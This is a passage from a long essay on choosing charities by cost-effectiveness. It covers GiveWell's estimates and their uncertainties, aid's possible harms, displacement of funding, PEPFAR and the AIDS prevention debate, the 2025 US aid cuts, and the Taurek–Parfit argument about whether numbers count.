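GiveWell publishes an average cost for each charity it recommends. It estimates that saving a life cost $5,500 with malaria nets and, in the same years, $4,500 with cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, $4,000 with medicine to prevent malaria and $3,500 with vitamin A. It rounds these figures up to the nearest $500 because its models can't reliably detect smaller differences.

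The most recent estimate for nets comes from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), published in August. The report explains why GiveWell is spending $276 million, its largest grant ever, on nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it estimates that malaria contributes to more than half of all deaths of children under five. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,100 each.

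This estimate is very uncertain. GiveWell compares its programmes with a benchmark, traditionally the good that cash does for very poor families, and its best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. But it thinks there is a one in four chance that the true figure is below 5.4 and a one in four chance that it is above 20.8. If the cost of preventing a death varies in inverse proportion, there is a 50% chance that it is between about $3,000 and $12,000. The comparison with cash also depends on a moral judgment about how much a life is worth relative to a higher income. In its 2023 net report, GiveWell valued preventing a young child's death at 116 times the value of doubling one person's spending for a year.

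Before making the grant, GiveWell checked its model against the results of earlier net campaigns, according to *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. Because campaigns reach provinces at different times, its researchers could compare nearby households on either side of a provincial border, where only one side had new nets. They found less malaria and fewer child deaths where the nets had recently arrived. GiveWell then hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and is reviewing the results.

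Another doubt concerns what "saving a life" means. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* describes a five-year programme that gives a million children medicine to prevent malaria. If the medicine prevents 2,500 deaths each year, GiveWell assumes that the programme saves 12,500 children. But if the same frail children would have died each year, the programme would save only 2,500 children, five times each, and the true cost per child would be five times as high. GiveWell presents this as the worst case. The true figure probably lies in between, because many malaria deaths depend on bad luck as well as frailty.

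### How wide is the spread?

Ord's main evidence was the same 2006 survey that gave the price of the eye operation. It contains estimates for 108 health programmes in poor countries, ranging from 0.02 to 300 DALYs prevented per $1,000, with a median of 5. The worst programme was surgery for a cancer that affects people with AIDS. The best was 15,000 times as cost-effective as that and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a donor divided their money equally among all 108, the best fifth would do 80 per cent of the good.

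Ord accepts that these are estimates and the true differences may be smaller. But even if the best programmes are a tenth as good as estimated and the worst are ten times better, the gap is still 150-fold. Ord concludes that cost-effectiveness matters far more than most other ethical concerns about health spending. For example, he thinks it may be unfair to treat a million people in a fairly rich city while neglecting the poorer countryside, but not nearly as bad as losing 99 per cent of the benefit.

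80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) compares the best 2.5 per cent of programmes with the median and the mean in several sets of data. These comparisons are more useful to a donor than the ratio of best to worst, since few donors are considering the worst programme. The mean is a better guide than the median to what a donor gives up by choosing carelessly, because it is the result they could expect from picking at random. It is much higher than the median because a few excellent programmes raise the average.

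| Programmes compared | Median | Mean | Best 2.5% | Best 2.5% compared with median | Best 2.5% compared with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, 2006 survey (DALYs per $1,000) | 5 | 23 | 250 | 52 times | 11 times |
| Health in poor countries, later edition (DALYs per $1,000) | 4 | 17 | 170 | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK (healthy years per £1,000) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 120 times | 15 times |
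| Schooling in poorer countries (years of learning per $100) | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 220 times | 20 times |
| Schooling in the UK (extra months of learning per £100) | 3.75 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

The pattern Ord found appears in most of the data, though British schooling is a clear exception. The table also broadly supports the guide-dog argument, since the best British health programmes produce fewer healthy years for £1,000 than the average programme in a poor country produces for $1,000. Among about 370 American social policies, on matters such as crime and education, around 19 per cent left people worse off overall.

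80,000 Hours thinks donors shouldn't take these ratios literally. It estimates that the best programmes a donor can identify in advance are about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average measurable programme in the same field. It expects a wider spread when the comparison includes work whose results nobody can measure beforehand, such as research.

These data also compare types of programme, whereas a donor has to choose a charity. A badly run charity can waste money on an excellent programme, which widens the gap between charities. But many charities run several programmes, and mixing good ones with bad ones brings their averages closer together.

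A gap of 3 to 10 times weakens Ord's claim that other ethical concerns are small by comparison. It is hard to see how fairness between city and countryside could outweigh a hundredfold difference in the good two health programmes do, but it might outweigh a threefold one. The argument for choosing by cost-effectiveness is therefore much stronger when a donor compares a rich country with a poor one than when they compare two sensible health programmes in the same poor country.

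### Why the best estimates shrink

Estimates for the best programmes tend to fall when researchers look more closely. Suppose ten charities each prevent one death for every $10,000, but an evaluator's estimates contain random errors, so that some charities look twice as good as they are and others half as good. The evaluator will recommend the one that seems to prevent a death for $5,000, and donors to that charity will do half as much good as they expect. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It happens even when nobody cheats, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select charities whose errors made them look best. It also favours programmes with weak evidence, since their estimates contain the largest errors.

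In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this kind of choice ten thousand times. The estimate for the top charity was typically about 25 per cent too high. But that charity really was the best slightly more than half the time, and otherwise it was usually one of the best three.

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes how GiveWell tries to correct for the problem by discounting evidence it finds doubtful. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their incomes as adults by 10 per cent. GiveWell thinks this is implausibly large, given that the treatment had little effect on things like years of schooling and nobody has repeated the result. It therefore counts only 13 per cent of the effect, or a rise in income of 1.3 per cent. The evidence for malaria medicine is much better, so GiveWell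 barely discounts it.

Noah Haber, who won a prize from GiveWell for criticising its methods, proposed a stricter rule. GiveWell would estimate a range of possible results for each programme and rank programmes by a figure near the bottom of the range, such as the result a programme has an 80 per cent chance of beating. GiveWell declined because it has already reduced the doubtful inputs and thinks a second reduction would move its estimates further from what it believes. It admits that it can't tell whether its reductions are right, since it never learns the true effect.

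Costs also rise because donors use up the cheapest opportunities. Ord estimates that eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion and has saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each, but today's donors can't fund that again. GiveWell (2024) expects the cost of saving a life to keep rising. Prices can also fall, sometimes because campaigners force them down, and a calculation that assumes today's prices won't change doesn't account for this.

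### Aid that does harm

Some philosophers think the more serious problem is what evaluators leave out. In "Poverty Is No Pond" (2011), Leif Wenar argues that donors seldom know how their money will affect poor people in the long run. Someone who pulls a child from a pond can see that the child is safe, but an aid project may draw nurses away from public clinics or enrich corrupt officials, and the organisations that report on the project have little reason to look for such effects. In a 2024 essay for *Wired*, "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", Wenar criticised GiveWell for telling donors how many lives their gifts would save without being as clear about the harm those gifts might do.

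Larry Temkin, who had long urged people to give to the needy, came to share some of these worries. In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), Temkin draws on the economist Angus Deaton, who argues that foreign aid weakens the bond between governments and citizens, because a government has less reason to listen to its people when foreigners, rather than taxpayers, fund its clinics. Temkin also discusses the refugee camps at Goma, in what was then Zaire, after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers had fled there among the refugees, and they took control of the camps and used the aid to rebuild their forces.

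GiveWell counts some of the harms that worry Wenar. Net campaigns take government health staff away from other work. GiveWell values the government resources they use at $0.15 to $0.35 per net and reduces its estimate of the benefits accordingly. In the Congo it assumes that 8 per cent of nets go missing before delivery, and GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025) raises the concern that corruption and poor roads lead to further, unrecorded losses. GiveWell also worries that its latest grant could overload the national malaria programme, because it will help to pay for 31 campaigns, compared with 21 in the previous funding cycle.

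In a 2024 reply to Wenar, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that a list of harms is no use to a donor until someone weighs them against the benefits. The net trials help with this because they counted child deaths from all causes. If a net campaign had taken nurses away from other sick children and some of those children had died in the trial areas, their deaths would have reduced the measured benefit. Such deaths would also have reduced the benefit measured in GiveWell's comparison of Congolese provinces.

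Neither kind of study could detect the slow political damage that Temkin and Deaton fear. MacAskill replied in "Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism" (2019) that Temkin offered too little evidence for such a sweeping worry. Well-known critics of aid mostly attack large transfers to governments, and several of them praise health programmes such as the campaign against smallpox. A bed net also seems unlikely to help a bad government as much as a cash grant to its treasury, though it does save the government from having to buy the net.

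Temkin raises a further possibility, that each donor might do right by giving even though donors together do harm. For example, suppose a government stops looking after its clinics once foreigners pay for more than half of the country's health care. If foreigners already pay for much more than half, one more gift saves a child without making the government neglect its clinics any further, so each donor has good reason to give. But if none of them had given, the government might have built a health service that saved more children than the donors did.

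A single donor in this situation would help nobody by stopping. Temkin's worry gives very large funders a stronger reason for caution than it gives the donor with $5,000, because large funders' decisions can change what a government does. GiveWell expects to supply about two thirds of the money for net campaigns in the Congo between 2027 and 2029, and lists the effect on other funders among its main uncertainties.

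### What your own gift adds

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears raise a different problem in "The Hidden Zero Problem" (2019). They point out that the good done by a gift is the product of three numbers: how much good the charity does with each extra unit of activity, how much extra activity it undertakes when its budget grows, and how much its budget grows when you give. If any of the three is zero, your gift does nothing. Evaluators may study the first number carefully and miss that the last is zero.

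Suppose a foundation has decided that a malaria-net charity should have exactly $50 million this year and will pay whatever other donors don't. If you give $100, the foundation gives $100 less. The charity buys the same number of nets as it would have without your gift, and you have in effect given $100 to the foundation. Budolfson and Spears think this risk is greatest for the charities that evaluators recommend, because rich donors are watching them.

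GiveWell accepts much of the reasoning and calls the effect "funging". GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) says that if you give $50 to its vitamin A charity, it may send $50 less there and $50 more to malaria nets. Your gift would then still do good, but somewhere else. Budolfson and Spears's figure of zero for your gift's impact is right only if the money you free up sits in a bank or goes to something useless.

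GiveWell also avoids the simplest form of the mistake by estimating the marginal effect of each grant. In its hypothetical example, a charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is common and saving a life costs $5,000, so later gifts go to places where it costs $8,000. GiveWell's estimates for real grants show similar differences. In March 2024 it paid for malaria medicine through the same charity in two places, and estimated the cost of saving a life at about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

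The Congo grant shows how large the displacement can be. It pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks it will lead to only about 46 million more than families would otherwise have received. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. It will now spend that money on delivering the nets GiveWell has bought. GiveWell's estimate of 67,000 deaths prevented is based only on the additional nets.

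*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a Forum post from August 2026, argues that the Against Malaria Foundation still needs small gifts after receiving $276 million, because the grant covers only one country for three years. On this view, the grant affects when the charity will spend your money more than whether it can use it.

Charities buy nets in bulk, so a small gift will almost certainly not change how many they order. But if a charity orders 10,000 at a time, your $5 has about a one in 10,000 chance of paying for another batch. Multiplying that chance by the size of the batch gives an average of one extra net, the same as if charities bought nets singly. Budolfson has criticised this kind of reasoning about shoppers, arguing that shops and suppliers have so much slack that one purchase is far less likely to make a difference than the average suggests. A charity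 that spends nearly everything it receives has much less slack than a supermarket, so the reasoning is more reliable for donations.

Even a lot of displacement would not change which charity does more good in the earlier example, where charity A prevents one death per $100,000 and charity B one per $5,000. Suppose nobody else funds A, so every dollar given to it counts in full, while gifts to B partly replace money others would have given. B still does more good unless displacement cancels more than 95 per cent of its effect. In its 2023 report, GiveWell estimated a 20 to 60 per cent chance, depending on the country, that other funders would have replaced its money for nets. If B were only twice as cost-effective as A, displacement at the upper end of that range would make A the better choice.

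## AIDS treatment in Africa: a test of choosing by cost

In 2002, AIDS was killing about two million people a year, most of them in Africa. Antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus HIV from multiplying in the body, had made the disease survivable in rich countries. But patients must take them for life, and very few Africans could get them. Donors could pay for the drugs or for preventing new infections, for example by screening donated blood and handing out condoms. Most economists who compared the two by cost advised putting prevention first. The United States paid for treatment on a huge scale anyway, and saved millions of lives.

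The story seems to count against choosing by cost. How much it does so depends on what the economists got wrong.

### Treatment or prevention

*Cost-effectiveness of HIV/AIDS interventions in Africa* (Creese, Floyd and colleagues, 2002) reviewed more than 60 reports and used the best 24 to compare 31 interventions. The cheapest, at $1 per DALY prevented, were safer blood transfusions, and condoms combined with treatment for other sexually transmitted diseases, aimed at the people most at risk. Tuberculosis treatment, HIV testing with counselling, and drugs that stop mothers infecting their babies all cost less than $75 per DALY. Antiretroviral drugs for adults cost several hundred dollars per DALY.

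Also in *The Lancet*, Elliot Marseille, Paul Hofmann and James Kahn argued in *HIV prevention before HAART in sub-Saharan Africa* (2002) that prevention was at least 28 times as cost-effective as HAART, the standard combination of three antiretroviral drugs. According to a press release from UCSF (2002), where Marseille and Kahn worked, they put treatment at $350 per DALY, the price of a year's drugs for one patient from the Indian manufacturer Cipla. This estimate favored treatment by leaving out the cost of doctors, clinics and tests and assuming that patients never missed a dose. Six kinds of prevention cost an average of $12.50 per DALY. At those prices, $1 million would prevent about 2,900 DALYs if spent on treatment and 80,000 if spent on prevention.

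The three authors wanted donors to fund the drugs mainly in demonstration projects until prevention programmes had reached most people. Marseille didn't think anyone should have had to choose between prevention and treatment, since a dime a day from every American would have paid for both. But governments had promised far less, and Marseille thought that until they gave more, funders had to ask where the money would save the most lives.

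In January 2003, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years, largely to treat two million people in Africa and the Caribbean. The programme became PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. Some economists objected, including Emily Oster, who wrote in *Forbes* in 2005 that "the same dollars spent on prevention would save more lives." A 2006 survey of health programmes, which Toby Ord used to show how far charities differ, ranked antiretroviral treatment 45th out of 60 ways of fighting the most harmful diseases.

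PEPFAR reports that it has saved 26 million lives, according to *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2009, updated May 2026), by the health research group KFF. Congress has given it more than $130 billion, or about $5,000 per life saved, which is close to GiveWell's average for malaria nets. The comparison is very rough, because PEPFAR made the estimate itself and part of the money went to an international fund that also fights malaria and tuberculosis. Even so, a programme that economists considered poor value seems to have done about as much good per dollar as a charity that donors now choose for its cost-effectiveness.

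### What the economists took as fixed

In the Center for Global Development's *How Economists got Africa's AIDS Epidemic Wrong* (2023), Justin Sandefur, an economist at the think tank, argues that his fellow economists made a mistake in their analysis rather than being heartless. They treated the price of the drugs and the size of the aid budget as fixed when both could change.

The price of treatment had already fallen a long way. A year of the first HIV drugs cost about $100,000 per patient in 1993. Combinations of three drugs cost about $20,000 by 1997, and the cheapest treatment cost about $300 by 2003. After PEPFAR switched to generic drugs in 2006, the price was $150. *Estimates of the Cost-Effectiveness of HIV Interventions* gives figures for Africa in 2000 that show how much the comparison between treatment and prevention depended on drug prices.

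| Price of the drugs | Cost per year of life saved | Compared with HIV testing and counselling ($22) | Compared with blood screening ($3.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price in 2000 | $10,707 | 486 times as much | 3,196 times as much |
| Discounted price from large drug companies | $560 | 25 times as much | 167 times as much |
| Generic drugs, as proposed | $140 | 6 times as much | 42 times as much |

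An economist who used the full price would have been badly wrong within a few years, but Marseille and his co-authors had already used a generic price of $350. At $150, prevention would still have looked 12 times as cost-effective as treatment, so the later fall in drug prices isn't enough to show that their advice was mistaken. Sandefur says, in a longer version of the argument, that most of the fight for cheaper drugs happened before PEPFAR began.

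Sandefur's point about the budget is more important. American foreign aid had stayed at around $20 billion a year in real terms for half a century, but rose to about $35 billion by the end of Bush's presidency, partly because of PEPFAR. The White House set a health target and then asked what it would cost. Doctors who had treated patients in Uganda and Haiti showed officials that the drugs worked in very poor places, which persuaded them to find the money. Sandefur thinks that without PEPFAR, Congress might have spent nothing extra on health in poor countries. If so, the economists were comparing treatment with a prevention programme that nobody was going to fund.

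Several of Sandefur's colleagues replied in the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa’s AIDS Epidemic “Analytically Wrong”?*. They point out that Bush described only $10 billion of the $15 billion as new money, so at least $5 billion would probably have gone to other aid. They also doubt that AIDS treatment was the only cause that could have persuaded Congress to spend more.

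On the 2002 figures, that $5 billion is enough to reverse Sandefur's conclusion. Spending the whole $15 billion on treatment at $350 per DALY would prevent 43 million DALYs, while spending only the $5 billion on prevention at $12.50 would prevent 400 million. Treatment would do more good only if less than a twenty-eighth of its budget would otherwise have gone to prevention at $12.50 per DALY. But nobody could have spent $5 billion at that price. Once a country screens all its donated blood, for example, more money for screening achieves nothing. The economists had compared average costs, but a funder with billions to spend needed to know how much good additional money would do.

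### The evidence for prevention

Some of the cheap prevention probably didn't work. In Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sandefur examines the evidence behind Oster's 2005 estimate that treating other sexually transmitted infections could prevent about a quarter of new HIV infections, at $3.67 per year of life. Oster relied on a trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, in which such treatment cut new HIV infections by 40 per cent. A 2019 review covered nine such trials, and only the one in Mwanza had succeeded. Several of the disappointing results had already appeared when Oster was writing. Oster explained why one of them should count for less, but didn't mention three others. The very low cost estimate looks like an example of the optimizer's curse.

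Mead Over, an economist who advised PEPFAR, defends prevention by arguing that these trials may have hidden some of its benefit, because researchers had a duty to give basic advice about HIV to everyone, including the comparison group. This is possible, but it only shows that prevention might have worked. That was a weak reason to choose it over drugs that doctors could already see bringing dying patients back to health. Treatment also turned out to do more good than anyone knew in 2002, because people who take the drugs reliably almost never pass the virus on.

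Sandefur's colleagues conclude that economists should keep making estimates but make them better. An analyst in 2003 could have calculated the value of treatment at several possible drug prices, and done the same for the alternatives. With active efforts to lower prices, the cost of pneumonia vaccines later fell by 43 per cent and that of hepatitis C treatment by 90 per cent. His colleagues write that if PEPFAR was the best choice available, decision-makers "got lucky", because they hadn't compared it with anything else. Sandefur doesn't reject cost-effectiveness analysis either, and the two sides mostly disagree about how badly economists used it.

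His colleagues are right about the principle. Every error in this story was about how much good the money would do, so funders who try to do the most good should correct such errors. But this doesn't show that treatment was the best choice. No country got the programme that Marseille and his co-authors proposed, so nobody knows what it would have achieved. The commitment to treatment was also open-ended. Over warned in 2010 that patients who had started on the drugs had a claim to keep getting them, which would leave PEPFAR less money to prevent new infections.

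An individual donor with $5,000 can't change the price of a drug or persuade Congress to double the aid budget, so they can reasonably treat prices and budgets as fixed. But they could give the money to people who are trying to change them.

### Paying for political change

Much of the credit for cheap AIDS drugs goes to activists, and to policymakers and manufacturers in India, Brazil and Thailand, who created a market for generic versions. They had to get around trade rules, introduced in 1995, that required countries to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. Suppose our donor had received an appeal from these campaigners in 1999. No trial had shown that campaigning worked, and no one had estimated its cost per DALY. A donor looking for the lowest proven cost per life would have rejected the appeal.

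Critics of effective altruism think this mistake is typical of the movement. Zuolo (2018), in *Efficiently Ethical*, summarises an argument by Amia Srinivasan and Lisa Herzog that donors can't really help the worst-off without tackling the political causes of their poverty. Srinivasan's version appears in "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" (2015), her review of a book by MacAskill. In "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" (2017), Iason Gabriel discusses a case very like this one, in which a foundation must choose between giving out condoms, which is more cost-effective, and supplying antiretroviral drugs. Gabriel suggests that people who are already ill may have a right to treatment, which a ranking by cost leaves out.

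In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Crary uses "measurability bias" to mean a preference for simple projects with quick, measurable results. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities much as GiveWell rates charities for people. Six of the eight farm-animal charities it recommended in 2019 worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. The group explained that it was more confident about the short-term effects of such reforms than the long-term effects of trying to change the whole system. Crary fears that donors who follow this advice will strengthen an industry that causes enormous suffering.

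Zuolo traces the bias to the idea of efficiency. An action is effective if it reaches a goal, but it is efficient only if it gets the most out of a *fixed* amount of resources. Sandefur thinks this assumption of fixed resources misled economists about AIDS. Zuolo only partly agrees with the critics, though. He accepts that changing institutions may do far more good in the end than handing out medicine, but asks how anyone could be sure of affecting something so complicated.

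Brian Berkey answers the critics in "The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism" (2018), arguing that nothing in the movement's basic commitments excludes political action. If a campaign for cheap generics would have saved more lives than the same money spent on nets, donors should have supported the campaign. Critics who think it would have done so disagree with effective altruists only about the facts, not the principle. Anyone who would support the campaign even if it did less good has a harder task, because they must justify their choice to the people it leaves worse off.

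Berkey's reply is convincing as a defence of the principle, but Crary's complaint about measurability is mainly about what evaluators do in practice. Evaluators could keep favouring measurable results even though nobody defends doing so, because donors need some estimate before giving and reliable estimates are rare for political campaigns. Suppose a $1 million campaign has one chance in a hundred of preventing 100,000 deaths. On average it prevents 1,000, at $1,000 each, which is much better than malaria nets. If the chance is instead one in 10,000, the average cost is $100,000 per death prevented, as bad as charity A in the earlier example. A donor can accept Berkey's principle and still not know which figure is closer to the truth.

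Crary also has a deeper objection, which doesn't depend on the difficulty of measurement. She thinks political movements try to change a society's norms, and that judging them only by their causal effects is confused. On her view, recognising what matters in such a struggle takes a trained sensitivity to the situation, so we can't do it from a neutral standpoint. She accepts that it is often right to aim at other people's well-being, but says justice sometimes requires something else, such as giving people what they are owed.

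This may be true, but it doesn't help a donor decide between the campaign for generics and a net charity, or between two campaigns. The campaigners themselves wanted people dying of AIDS to get drugs, so it seems odd to say that whether people got them is the wrong test of the campaign. Crary is more persuasive if she means only that it isn't the whole test. A campaign can also establish that poor people have a right to medicine, which may matter even in a year when it saves nobody.

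### When the money stopped

In January 2025, the new Trump administration froze American foreign aid. It ordered organisations to stop work, cancelled thousands of projects and later closed USAID, the government's aid agency. PEPFAR survived, but the administration limited what the programme could pay for.

Some analysts predicted the death toll by multiplying the money cut by the lives saved per dollar. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* compares one such estimate, about 200,000 additional deaths a year, with an estimate of 30,000 over five years from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity. The first estimate did not allow for any response to the cuts, but officials gave priority to lifesaving services and African governments filled some of the gaps. The number of people on PEPFAR-supported treatment fell in 31 countries,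 by a total of 3.7 million, including 2.9 million in South Africa, but in most countries it had recovered by the end of the financial year. The Center warns that the data probably contain reporting errors and that the long-term harm could be greater, because countries may have been using up old stocks of drugs.

The same assumption could make a programme look better than it is. If other governments would have paid for some of the treatment that PEPFAR provided, PEPFAR saved fewer than 26 million lives.

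The cuts fell most heavily on prevention, the opposite of what economists had recommended in 2002. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) reports that PEPFAR was supporting 20.3 million people on treatment in the third quarter of 2025, almost the same as a year earlier. But 41 per cent fewer people started taking drugs to prevent infection, and 16 per cent fewer started treatment. The number of girls and young women who completed a large prevention programme fell by 86 per cent, though part of the fall may be because organisations no longer had to report the figure. If new infections rise as a result, the deaths will come years later, so they are easy to overlook when budgets are set.

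### Choosing what to rescue

Private donors could replace only a tiny part of the lost aid. *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs* (Beaty, 2025) reported that emergency funds raised more than $125 million in eight months, about a fifth of 1 per cent of what the United States spent on foreign aid in 2023. A group made up largely of former USAID staff offered to help donors decide what to save, and called this work Project Resource Optimization (PRO).

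The Center for Global Development's *Building the Future of Aid* describes how the PRO team chose projects. They began with 22,700 projects worth $35.5 billion and removed the countries and types of work where money was least likely to save lives or end extreme poverty. This left about 2,000 projects, which they cut to 600 after reading descriptions and talking to experts. They then asked the organisations running these projects what they could do with much less money, and ended up with a list of 55 projects that needed $98.5 million in total. Robert Rosenbaum, who helps lead PRO, explains in *How to Triage Billions in Aid Cuts* that the team started with treatments that already had strong evidence behind them, from a list compiled at Johns Hopkins University. They also included some unfinished research, since paying the last $200,000 of a $1.5 million study can save all its results.

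Organisations often had to shrink their projects to get onto the list. Helen Keller Intl, a nutrition charity, offered donors a $1.5 million version of a programme in Nigeria that had cost $7 million a year. By September 2025, donors had funded the whole first list, which by then had about 80 projects. DIV Fund's *Project Resource Optimization* (PRO) now puts the total at more than $140 million for over 90 projects, which it expects to reach 42 million people. That is little more than $3 a person, but the count includes people who receive a single dose of medicine, so it is a poor measure of how many lives the money saves. A better guide is a vaccination project in Mozambique, to which four donors gave $2 million. PRO expects it to prevent 550 deaths of young children, at about $3,600 each.

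The PRO team acknowledge that they didn't consider education, democracy or human rights, because they counted only lives saved and extreme poverty reduced. They also left out work that was too big for private donors, such as a network that gives early warning of famines. They stress that the rejected projects were not necessarily a waste of money. A further Center for Global Development analysis reviewed supply and procurement projects, and others with vague descriptions, that the original search had set aside. It lists twelve large lifesaving awards that the government had cancelled after committing $2.5 billion to them. Private donors could hardly have paid for these, so a list of the most cost-effective projects for donors can leave out some of the most important losses.

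GiveWell had to make similar choices in 2025, when it made 25 emergency grants worth about $53 million, out of the $418 million it gave that year. Most of the money went to malaria, because GiveWell already knew which programmes worked and whom to ask about them. Some of its best grants were promises of funding. For example, it set aside about $3.2 million so that charities in six countries could prepare to give children malaria medicine before the rainy season, while they waited to hear whether American money would arrive. In some cases it did, and GiveWell didn't have to pay for the campaigns themselves.

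GiveWell did very little for HIV at first. PEPFAR had funded the most cost-effective HIV work for so long that GiveWell had never studied the field closely, and it couldn't make good decisions quickly. GiveWell (2025) now sees HIV as a priority, partly because the American government has signalled that it will do less for sex workers and men who have sex with men. Protecting these groups can be unusually cost-effective because they are at high risk. Choosing by cost can therefore direct money to people whom governments neglect for political reasons, but only after someone has done the research.

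GiveWell's director of research, Teryn Maddox, also described a grant that took too long, for clinics and malnutrition treatment in an area of northern Cameroon with a shifting refugee population. GiveWell tried hard to calculate a precise death rate, although several rougher checks already suggested that the programme was good enough. Maddox expects to rely more on such checks, especially for work such as strengthening supply chains, where a precise model isn't suitable. This is a practical answer to the charge of measurability bias, but GiveWell still has to compare everything with malaria nets.

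Maddox disagreed with the many donors who assumed that GiveWell should drop its usual work to deal with the cuts. Most funding for lifesaving programmes had returned by the end of 2025, and much of the aid had never been very cost-effective. For each young child who died of malaria, for example, Thailand received about 20 times as much American malaria money as Nigeria. Maddox guesses that even if USAID had chosen its health programmes perfectly, only 5 to 10 per cent of the spending would have met GiveWell's standard.

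Dean Karlan, who was USAID's chief economist when the cuts began, thinks some donors were right to hesitate for a different reason. If private donors fund the programmes a government abandons, the government may be more willing to abandon others. As with fair shares, though, the government's failure doesn't reduce the patients' need. The worry would be serious if donors could replace most of the money, but a government that withdraws billions is unlikely to be counting on $140 million from charity.

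## One life or five: do the numbers count?

Anyone who ranks charities by deaths prevented per dollar assumes that it is better to prevent five deaths than one. Almost everyone agrees, but Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that nobody has a duty to save a larger group just because it is larger.

In Taurek's main case, which he took from Philippa Foot, you own the whole supply of a drug that six strangers will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it. The other five need only a fifth each. You have made no promises to any of them. Most people think you must save the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

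### Worse for whom?

Suppose the drug belonged to David. If you told him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six people, the worse outcome is the one in which they die. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug and wrongs nobody by doing so, because none of the five has a claim on it.

Taurek thinks that if David may put his own life first, then someone else who owns the drug and likes David may put David's life first too. He takes this as evidence that there was never a duty to save the five, because merely liking David wouldn't release you from a real duty. An army doctor who has a duty to treat five soldiers, for example, can't escape it by saying that he would rather save a friend.

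Taurek also argues that we shouldn't add up different people's losses. If a fire threatens six equally valuable objects, and you can save either five in one room or one in another, you will save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to you. But Taurek thinks David's death matters because of what David loses. Each of the other five would lose as much as he would, and none would lose more because the other four died too. Similarly, if many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Taurek therefore compares David's loss with each other person's loss separately, and finds them equal every time.

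Since Taurek cares equally about all six, he would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance of survival. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Doggett (2009) points out in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* that Taurek probably doesn't think anyone *must* toss a coin. He denies only that you have to save the five.

Tossing a coin to decide whom to save seems absurd for a public rescuer. Suppose a volcano erupts on an island where most people are waiting at the north end and a few at the south. A Coast Guard captain who tossed a coin and sailed south would cause outrage. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he bases it on the islanders' joint ownership of the ship. If none of them knew beforehand where they would be during an eruption, they would all have agreed to a rule of saving the larger group,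 which gives each of them the best chance of survival. They could agree to this without thinking that more deaths are worse.

This reasoning fails if some islanders already know that they live in the south, since the rule gives them a smaller share of the benefit. Taurek then imagines that the islanders, once safe themselves, offer the ship to a poorer island nearby. He doubts that sending it to the crowded north port first, as most of us would, shows equal concern for everyone on the poorer island. Donors are in much the same position as the ship's owners. People who will get malaria and people who will get a rare disease that is expensive to treat often live in different places, and they never agreed on a rule for spending a stranger's money.

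### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David's permission to save himself is agent-relative, meaning that it allows him to give priority to his own life but doesn't allow everyone else to give priority to it. David would have to die to save the five, whereas you would lose nothing by saving them. If you loved David, you would lose a great deal by letting him die, and that could explain why you may save him. But it wouldn't follow that you may save him if he were a stranger.

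Taurek thinks you may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life. If other people may always do for you what you may do for yourself, then someone who could easily save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm may choose the arm. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but few other people will. Parfit thinks it is more plausible that such permissions are agent-relative, meaning that you may put your own arm first but a stranger may not do so on your behalf.

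Parfit also defends adding up losses. Someone might sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, although they would never feel all fifty at once. We understand what it means to say that the headaches involve more suffering in total. Parfit thinks we mean the same thing when fifty people have one headache each, so the idea of a total can't be confused just because no one feels all of it.

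This doesn't show that the total matters morally. A person who accepts a migraine to avoid fifty headaches gets the benefit as well as the pain, whereas David gets nothing in return for dying. Taurek could therefore agree that there is more suffering when more people suffer, but deny that this makes the outcome worse. He would then have to say that a million people in agony is no worse than one. The only other person Parfit knew of who believed this was C. S. Lewis.

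Taurek's most appealing claim is that tossing a coin treats everyone equally. Parfit replies that saving the larger group does so too: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He accepts that there is some reason to toss a coin, since David is unlucky to need the whole supply. But tossing a coin doesn't remove the bad luck and may only move it from David to the other five.

### Breaking the tie

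Parfit's reply will satisfy people who think that outcomes can be better or worse overall. Many non-consequentialists want to defend saving the five without relying on that idea, because they think a moral rule must be justifiable to each person separately. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show that this is possible. Kamm restates her argument in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005).

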